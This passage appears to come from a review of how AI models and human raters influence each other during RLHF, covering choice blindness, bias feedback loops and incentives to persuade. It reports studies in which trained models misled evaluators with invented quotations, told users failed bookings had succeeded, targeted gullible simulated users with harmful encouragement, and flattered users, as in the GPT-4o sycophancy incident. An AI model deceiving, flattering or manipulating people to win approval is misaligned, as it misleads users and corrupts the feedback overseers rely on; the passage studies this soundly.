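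Some participants said they kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. Most of those who never reported a swap assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One person was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, but went on to give reasons for choosing photographs they had not chosen.

The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when the participant said nothing. With faces, this happened even for swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence that people noticed the swaps. It could also mean that people reacted without becoming aware of the swap, or noticed it and then forgot.

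Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a report if it clearly described the original choice. By that rule, Wu's participants would have reported up to 87 of the 200 swaps, or 43.5%, instead of 9%. The nine people who described the swapping only in the questionnaire may have noticed it earlier and chosen not to mention it. Wu recruited only people whose previous work on the site had an approval rate of at least 95%, so some might have worried that a complaint would make them look careless. Unlike the political experiments, Wu's study also had no button for correcting the displayed choice, so participants would have had to write their objection in the box meant for their reasons.

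Wu argues that noticing a wrong label makes no difference to training if the rater says nothing, because the error stays in the data either way. This is correct, but raters who keep quiet and raters who don't notice need different solutions. Those who keep quiet might report errors if the tool had a button for it and nobody lost pay for using it, but a button wouldn't help those who don't notice.

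### Remembering the original answer

People may also remember their original answer even when they don't notice that someone has altered it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a scale from 1 to 10. The software changed three of each person's ratings by three points, and participants noticed about 41% of these changes.

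The researchers then told everyone that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. People recalled the exact number for 46% of both the altered and the unaltered ratings. They gave the altered number in only about 3% of cases. The difference in accuracy between changes they had noticed and those they had missed could easily have been due to chance. The false ratings had a small effect. Recalled ratings for the altered faces were off by about half a point on average, compared with about a quarter of a point for the others, and tended to lean towards the false number.

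These participants remembered their earlier judgements much better than the students who read about spanking did. They had to think back only a short time, but it may matter more that the students' beliefs had changed. If seeing a false rating barely changes a person's view of a face, they can infer their old rating from their current view and be roughly right. Sagana and colleagues accept that some people may have rated the faces again instead of remembering their earlier ratings.

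Other experiments found larger effects on memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, secretly altered some of their answers about it and asked them to justify the altered versions. Most participants accepted a false answer, and most of those who did later changed their account of the film to match. Only a small minority made the same change when their answer had not been altered. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review by Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), reports that people tend to credit good features to the option they chose. When they are mistaken about which option they chose, they remember the one they believe they chose more favourably.

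The warning in the sympathy experiment may explain part of the difference. People who know that some of their recorded ratings are false have a reason to search their memory instead of trusting the record. If a developer shows raters their first-week answers and the record contains an error, the raters may accept the error and move towards it. It would be safer to ask them first what they remember answering, then show them the record and make it easy to dispute.

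## Raters biased by a model trained on human labels

Wu reversed labels at random, but people's mistakes are often biased in one direction. A model trained on them can reproduce the bias and pass it on to the people who use it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from one group of people to a model, and from the model to a second group.

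### One lap of the loop

Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. This was mostly due to inexperience, as the rate fell from 57% in the first quarter of the session to about 52% after that.

The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of 300 new arrays as sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias, so the faces themselves were not the cause.

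Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 arrays on their own and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. They switched about a third of the time when their answer differed from the network's. The share of their first answers that were "sad" also rose, from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

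People gave their first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they can't have been copying it. They had picked up the network's tendency, and by the last block their answers had moved about three-quarters of the way from their baseline to the network's 65%. A rater might similarly judge a new pair of answers by a standard learned from a model's earlier answers.

By the last block, the second group's answers leaned 11 points towards "sad", compared with 3 points in the labels that trained the first network. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on those answers, so they observed only one pass through the feedback loop.

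### Why noisy labels made the bias worse

The researchers trained the network on four sets of labels to find out why it exaggerated the bias. Bias in the table is how far the share of "sad" answers exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
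| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

When the labels are random, the faces contain no information about them, so the network can learn only that "sad" is slightly more common. Its best strategy is to answer "sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. The network therefore turned a 3-point bias in the labels into a complete bias in its answers. When the labels are nearly all correct, the faces predict them well and the network gains little from favoring "sad".

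The participants' answers fall in between. The network could learn to recognise the obviously sad and obviously happy arrays. But suppose an ambiguous array looks sad to 53 people out of 100. The network has to give one answer for this array and every other one like it, and "sad" is more likely to match the label.

Raters' choices are noisy too, but a reward model would not exaggerate the bias in quite the same way, because it outputs scores instead of verdicts. If raters prefer cautious answers to bold ones 53% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, which correctly represents their slight preference.

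The exaggeration can come in the next step, when training pushes the language model towards higher scores. Suppose that the model starts out writing cautious and bold answers equally often, and that the usual penalty for departing from the starting version has a weight of 0.1. The mix with the best score after the penalty is then

share of cautious answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.12/0.1)) ≈ 0.77

Raters who were almost evenly divided would end up with a model that wrote cautious answers about three-quarters of the time. A weaker penalty would raise that share.

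### People in place of the network

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. These participants saw 100 arrays with the first group's answers and then judged ten new ones. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, indistinguishable from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people then worked with these human answers. They changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements, and their own first answers barely moved, from 50.6% "sad" at baseline to 51.5%, with no upward trend.

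The human chain did not amplify the bias, and there are two possible explanations. The network's answers were much more biased than the people's, and participants may also have trusted an AI more than a stranger. To separate these explanations, the researchers misled two more groups about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when it disagreed | "Sad" in first block | "Sad" in last block |
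|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% | 54.6% |

Both explanations were partly right. People adopted more of the bias when the answers were more biased and when they believed an AI had produced them. Raters are in the same position as the people in the first row, because they know a model wrote the answers.

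Trusting the network was reasonable, since it was right on 66% of arrays, slightly more than the 63% achieved by the people who trained it. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational for people to learn from a source that seems better than they are. But they may also learn its bias.

### Rating the influence of three algorithms

A separate experiment tested whether people knew how much an algorithm had influenced them. In each trial, participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving right. Each of the 120 participants did 30 trials alone and 30 with each of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage, and the biased algorithm's answers were about 25 points too high on average. The noisy algorithm made errors of about the same size as the biased one, but in both directions. As with the faces, participants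 gave their own estimate first.

With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments where people spent five blocks with a single algorithm. The biased one raised their estimates by 5.0 points, and the accurate one cut their errors by 3.6 points. A developer who prevented raters from learning anything from a model would therefore prevent the improvement as well as the bias.

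At the end of the main experiment, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They rated the accurate algorithm about 1.1 points higher than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot found that the two had been equally influential, and concluded that people underestimated the biased algorithm's effect.

This comparison is not straightforward, because it sets an increase in bias against an improvement in accuracy. The researchers put the two on a common scale in two ways. They divided each change by its baseline value, which is unreliable here because the baseline bias was close to zero. They also compared each algorithm's effect on a person with the effects of the other two, which shows how much the effects differed but not how large they were. Participants may also have been thinking of a different kind of influence, the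 weight they chose to give the algorithm in a joint answer on every trial. They had good reason to give the accurate algorithm more weight.

Comparing the biased and noisy algorithms is more informative, because both effects can be measured as bias. People's estimates were 2.7 points too high with the biased algorithm and 1.2 points too high with the noisy one. But they rated the biased algorithm's influence only about 0.2 points higher than the noisy one's, a difference that could be due to chance. They do not seem to have realised that the biased algorithm was steadily pushing their estimates up.

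A low rating could come from someone who hadn't noticed their estimates rising, or from someone who noticed but thought they were getting better at spotting dots moving to the right.

### After the suggestions stop

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that a bias picked up from an algorithm can last after people stop working with it, at least for the rest of a session. Glickman and Sharot did not test this. Vicente and Matute's participants played doctors looking for a fictitious disease in images of tissue with dark and light cells. They had a simple rule, such as that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased.

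A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each sample. It correctly diagnosed 50 of the 60 samples but misdiagnosed all ten of one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. People without the AI nearly always classified these correctly by following the rule. After the first phase, everyone continued without suggestions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the procedure with new participants, some of whom first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

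| Experiment | With the AI's suggestions | After the suggestions stopped | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |
| 2026, third experiment, with warning | 32% | 15% | 4–6% |

The bias also spread to samples that the AI had never classified. In the second 2023 experiment, the later phase included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not.

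Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third 2023 experiment, 81% said they had detected some. If that proportion was the same among those who used the AI first, about 19% of them had detected none. Even if these people later got every one of the relevant samples wrong, they would account for only 19 of the 33 percentage points in the table. The people who had detected mistakes must therefore have misclassified at least

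(33 − 19.3) / 80.7 ≈ 17%

of these samples themselves, more than twice the rate among people who had not yet used the AI.

The later experiments support the same conclusion. Participants who received no warning estimated that 19% to 22% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still adopted its errors. A rater could likewise accurately describe a model's faults to a developer and still have adopted some of them.

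This does not prove that people were unaware of following the AI. Some may have knowingly deferred to it on a medical question, or decided that they had misunderstood the rule. Someone can also know that an AI is sometimes wrong without knowing that it is always wrong about the same type of sample.

The warning's benefit is uncertain. In the experiment shown in the table, the difference between 24% and 15% could be due to chance, although an earlier experiment in the same paper found that people who read the warning made fewer errors overall.

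### Generative models and annotators

Those algorithms gave one-word or one-number answers, but people also pick up biases from generative models. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the images were of white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the images and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase.

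In four experiments by Allan, Azcona and colleagues (*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, 2025), 782 people chose character traits for strangers in photographs, first alone and then with advice. In two of the experiments, the advice was a description that GPT-3.5 wrote around traits the researchers had selected. Descriptions that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the original bias. People had the advice in front of them when they chose, so this doesn't show that they would keep the bias without it. Similarly, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system chose whichever racial group it favoured.

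Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran the study closest to a rater's job. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators labeled quotes from community discussions by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main experiment, five annotators read each of 200 quotes, either without help or with labels suggested by GPT-4. The researchers kept the labels that at least three of the five chose.

When annotators worked alone, a majority of them agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. All five annotators applied 8% of GPT-4's labels when working alone, and up to 38% when they could see the suggestions.

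A developer could easily mistake this for better data. The assisted annotators agreed with one another more and reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They failed about as many comprehension checks as the other annotators, so they weren't simply being careless. GPT-4 also appeared to improve, although its own labels had not changed. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers used the assisted annotators' labels as the correct answers.

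The effect was large enough to change the conclusions a reader might draw about the community. Annotators working alone found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while those with suggestions found 19. Some of the extra labels may have been right, since an annotator with 20 themes to remember will overlook some. But we can't tell how many were right from the agreement rate, because it rises whether the suggestions help annotators notice themes they had missed or annotators just accept them.

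People and models can also make the same errors without the model influencing anyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters and found a correlation of 0.87 in forecasts made before ChatGPT existed. It concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The comparison with control annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study rules out this explanation for the jump in agreement with GPT-4.

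### When raters and model move towards each other

A small mathematical model, meant only as an illustration, shows what a feedback loop in RLHF can do to the agreement rate. Let v be the raters' average view of rent control and s the position taken in the model's answers. In each round, the raters move a fraction a of the distance towards the model, and training moves the model a fraction b of the distance towards the raters:

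new v = v + a(s − v)

new s = s + b(v − s)

The gap between them is multiplied by (1 − a − b) each round, so with modest values of a and b it shrinks towards zero. The quantity bv + as stays the same throughout, because the changes in its two parts cancel out. When the raters and the model finally share a position, that position must therefore be

(b·v + a·s) / (a + b)

where v and s are the starting values. Suppose that the raters start at 0 and the model at 1, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. They meet at 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

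| Round | Raters | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

By round 10, the raters and the model agree almost completely. The developer might conclude that the model has learned the raters' views, but the raters have moved a quarter of the way to the model's original position.

If the two rates are swapped, the raters move faster than the model. The two meet at 0.75, with the raters covering most of the distance, but the gap still shrinks by 40% each round. A developer who records only the size of the gap would see the same figures in both cases, and also if the raters had never moved and training had closed the whole gap.

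This model is too optimistic in assuming that the raters and the model always meet somewhere between their starting points. In the face experiment, the network learned from people with a bias of 3 points and ended up with a bias of 15. Suppose that v and s now measure bias, with 0 as the unbiased answer, and that training moves the model towards k times the raters' bias instead of towards the bias itself. With k = 5 and the original values of a and b, both biases eventually grow by 20% a round until they reach the end of the scale.

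They would grow for any k above 1, unless something else reduced the raters' bias. If the raters also correct a fraction c of their own bias each round, the growth stops when c is greater than a(k − 1), which is 0.4 in this example. The people judging faces corrected their initial bias when they worked alone. Raters judging answers about rent control don't have equally clear facts to correct themselves by.

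Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show how misattributed influence could drive such a loop. In their mathematical model, people make their own noisy measurements of some quantity and also consult an AI that combines everyone's opinions. They treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. If N − 1 people consult the AI, which gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, then one round trip multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

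(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this number is greater than 1, the weight of old opinions grows exponentially while new measurements add weight at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, so having many users would not guarantee this outcome.

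Their evidence from real conversations is mixed. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, but in some cases it increased over time.

Data from outside the loop can prevent this kind of runaway agreement. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a system in which users choose among a model's outputs, the chosen outputs become its training data, and users' preferences drift towards what the model produces. If the model trains only on the chosen outputs, any type of output with a big enough head start takes over. If each round also includes enough fixed data from elsewhere, the system settles at the same point wherever it began.

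Their formal guarantee requires outside data to make up over 99% of each training batch, even if users choose their favourite output over their least favourite no more than 88% of the time. Smaller amounts helped in their experiments with an image generator and simulated users who preferred aeroplanes. Without outside data, aeroplanes went from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When outside data made up half of each batch, four other categories that the researchers wanted to protect each kept 6% to 8% of the images. However, the simulated preferences favoured aeroplanes from the start and moved at most 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. The experiments therefore mostly show the effect of repeated selection, and give little indication of how much outside data a developer would need if raters' views were changing quickly.

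For RLHF, the outside data would have to include judgements that the model had not influenced. Ratings collected before a project began would qualify, although they become outdated as the questions and facts change. New raters could supply fresh ratings, but some will have used the same model at home.

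## When training on approval rewards influence over the rater

Training on human approval could produce a persuasive model even if nobody instructs it to persuade. If some answers earn better ratings because reading them changed the rater's mind, training will make such answers more common. The network in the face experiment influenced people only as a side effect, because its training had ended before they saw its answers and their agreement could not change it. The chatbots that promoted sponsored books used persuasion only because researchers had instructed them to.

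### How persuasion can raise a score

The calculation below is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real raters. Suppose that views on rent control run from 0 to 100, that a rater's view is v and that an answer takes the position m. The rater's disapproval is the squared distance between them:

disapproval = (m − v)²

Now suppose that reading the answer moves the rater a fraction a of the way towards it before they give a rating. The remaining distance is (1 − a)(m − v), so

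disapproval after reading = (1 − a)²(m − v)²

Suppose a rater's view is at 40 on some scale, and their disapproval of an answer is the squared distance between their view and the answer's position. An answer at 60 that leaves the rater's view unchanged gets a disapproval of 20² = 400. An answer at 60 that moves the rater 30% of the way, to 46, gets 14² = 196, or 49% as much. A rater who scored the two answers separately would therefore prefer the persuasive one, even though both take the same position. If the model writes some persuasive answers by chance, training on the ratings will make such answers more common without the model intending it.

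The advantage is less direct when raters compare two answers side by side. They read both before choosing and judge both by the same altered view, so two answers at 60 would tie. Persuasion matters when the answers take different positions. An unpersuasive answer at 30 starts out closer to the rater's view of 40 than a persuasive answer at 60. But once the persuasive answer has moved the rater to 46, the distances are 16 and 14, and the answer at 60 wins. Over many comparisons, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to writing that wins this way. It will keep rewarding that writing in answers that no rater reads, even though it has no opinions to change.

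A model can also reduce disapproval by moving its answer towards the rater's view, which is sycophancy. This is easier than persuasion if the model can tell what the rater thinks, because an answer at 40 would reduce disapproval to zero. But no single answer can agree with everyone. If raters' views average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, the best answer is at 50, and the average disapproval is still 20² = 400. If that answer also moved every rater 30% of the way towards it, the average would fall to 196. Persuasion can therefore improve ratings even after the model has gained all it can from agreeing.

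The formula leaves out a lot, including that raters reward answers for being correct, clear or useful and may dislike one that seems pushy. It also predicts the same score from someone who believes a wrong answer for three minutes as from someone who adopts a new opinion for years, because it depends only on the rater's view when they give the rating. Most of the experiments below could detect only the short-term change.

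### Whose view should count

To remove this incentive, a developer would have to decide which version of the rater's view the model should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues worked through the options mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score everything a system does. They instead let the scores depend on θ, which stands for everything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action can get different scores at different times. Over H steps, the total is

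total score = R_θ(action 1) + R_θ(action 2) + … + R_θ(action H)

and the developer has to choose which θ to use in each term.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them now, and he doesn't want the system to show them to him even if he later comes to believe them. But if he did come to believe them, he would want to see them all the time. Each showing scores −100 by his original view and 100 by the believer's view.

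| Whose view scores the system | Best policy for the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Never show the theories | Holds him to his first view, even if he later has good reason to change it |
| Bob's at each step | Show them, if there are at least three steps | Accepts a loss now to make him easier to please later |
| Bob's at the end | Show them, even if there is only one step | Ignores any objection he had beforehand |

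In the second row, the first showing loses 100 points and the next regains them, so influence produces a net gain starting at the third step. In the third row, the gain is immediate because Bob is already a believer when he gives his verdict.

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the third row, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. They suggest this may help explain why RLHF produces models that flatter people or hide information from them. But they also say that training on a reward model can resemble the first row, because the developer fits the reward model first and then holds it fixed. The two comparisons fit different stages, since the raters' picks reflect their views after reading, and the reward model then preserves those views while the language model trains.

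Using the person's initial view holds them to it, and can also lead an AI system to change what they want by giving them what they asked for. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An AI system that served this ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and he would then hate being one.

Another option is to score answers by the view the person would have held without the system, which is the Y(0) of the attitude experiments. This avoids rewarding the model for some kinds of influence, but it also gives up the benefits of learning. For example, if a rater would otherwise have gone on believing that Jacob Zuma was president, the model's answers would be scored by that belief.

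Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that considers only the next step can't plan to win Bob over and collect the rewards later. But it may still choose clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later. A system that looked further ahead would account for that loss, but it would also gain more from other kinds of influence.

The most cautious of the eight options that Carroll and colleagues compare allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out any action. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight options either allows undesirable influence or is too restrictive to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples show that these failures are possible, but not how often they would occur with real raters.

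### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers then asked people to judge whether the answers were correct, and paid them more for accurate judgments.

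For the stories, 35 people with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes per question. They could consult the story, but it was several thousand words long. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted the model's answers to questions that both versions got wrong.

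| Task | Reward during training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Model of people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Model of general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs. When the researchers trained a model on correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

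The model's arguments became more convincing after RLHF. On a question about the effects of making academic journals free to read, the original model argued for the wrong option in general terms. The trained model chose the same option but supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

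The evaluators also reported how confident they were that each answer was correct, which gives some indication of whether they realised they were being misled. After RLHF, they more often reported 100% confidence in wrong answers about the stories and 75% confidence in wrong programs. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these figures, because the payments for the programming task discouraged people from saying they were unsure. Even so, a developer who searched for misleading answers by looking for uncertain ratings would have missed many of them.

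These people were misled about single answers. They had no earlier opinion about the story, and the researchers didn't check what they believed afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model better at winning approval for false claims, but not that the model will change its raters' views on anything they care about.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the training had cut each story to about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. The training had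 also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, which used stories and the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full story, and had the language model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

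The original paper's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier work had also lacked some of the information. The critics replied that those judges had other ways to check an argument. Carroll, who also led the work on Bob and his conspiracy theories, doesn't dispute the incentive to mislead people, but objects that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal training.

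People in the original study did accept more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that part. Their results suggest this happened because neither the model nor the reward model could tell which answers were right, so the model could only score better by sounding right. When both can tell, being right is an easier way to win approval. They also didn't test whether people would accept the 28% of answers their model still got wrong, so we don't know whether those answers were more convincing than before.

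Developers try to give their models the information they need, so few would cut the stories on purpose. But raters often can't check an answer in the time they have, and the reward model learns from their ratings. The original experiment may therefore be a better guide to tasks that are too hard for the raters than to RLHF in general.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

Ordinary users also provide feedback, usually by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on this kind of feedback from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected conversations, labelled the best with a thumbs-up and the worst with a thumbs-down, and adjusted the model to produce more conversations like the best and fewer like the worst.

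One study set up four kinds of conversation in which bad answers could earn good feedback. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good feedback for encouraging them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, they asked political questions in a way that revealed their own opinions.

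The model had already been through safety training and at first rarely gave harmful answers, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It had flattered users on political questions from the start, and it came to agree with even extreme opinions.

It may be unsurprising that a model learns bad habits when every user rewards them, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when responsive users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on describing the responsive users as gullible, so other clues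 could also allow the model to identify them.

A developer would find it hard to spot this in group averages, which were the most useful form of self-report in the persuasion experiments. If 2% of users felt pressured and all of them said so, the share of users reporting pressure would rise by only two percentage points. When 2% of users were responsive, the trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

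Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful therapy answers, even when it made up to three-quarters of the data, although it improved the model's test scores. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead, which the other model was less likely to catch.

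The experiment used simulated users, so it can't show that any real person's views changed. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot mostly supported what users already wanted or believed. The advice conversations come closest to influence, because the users were undecided and became much more likely to choose the harmful option after talking to the trained model. But the researchers had arranged for users who chose that option to have a good experience, a setup they themselves call unrealistic. The study shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

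Paid raters should be harder to target. A model in RLHF usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Williams and colleagues mention an exception for raters who talk with the model themselves and reveal something about what they think. A developer could reduce this risk by having raters judge other people's conversations with the model, but they might be worse at judging how useful the answers were to the person who asked.

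### An update that users liked

ChatGPT had a similar problem in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

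OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes.

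Before release, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

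The trial partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal, so it could not be an independent check on it. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The testers' doubts were more informative because the testers were asking whether the model behaved as it should, not just whether they liked its answers.

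Their doubts also show that people can notice something wrong with a model's manner. But OpenAI's account contains no measurements of users' opinions before and after using the model, so it doesn't show whether the flattery changed anyone's mind or, if so, whether they noticed.

OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Bob's case shows why this may not be enough. Although long-term feedback would count against a model whose flattery people came to regret, it would favour one that had permanently changed what satisfied them.

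### What people think of a model that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) has since tested how flattery affects people's judgement and what they think of the model afterwards. The researchers first asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 online forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

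They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got flattering replies and those who got critical ones.

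| Experiment | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendly style nor the supposed source of the reply made a detectable difference to these effects.

People also preferred the flattering model. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers the first and third experiments, participants rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained on any of these ratings would be rewarding the model that left people more convinced they were right.

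Most raters judge answers to other people's questions, so the imagined disputes resemble their work more than the live chat does. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because participants had no memories or feelings of their own to weigh against the reply.

The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. They had no comparison group that talked to a balanced chatbot or to none, and they collected no ratings before the chat. The one-point gap could mean that the flattering chatbot moved people from 4.5 up to 5 on the scale and the critical one moved them down to 4, or that only one of the chatbots had any effect.

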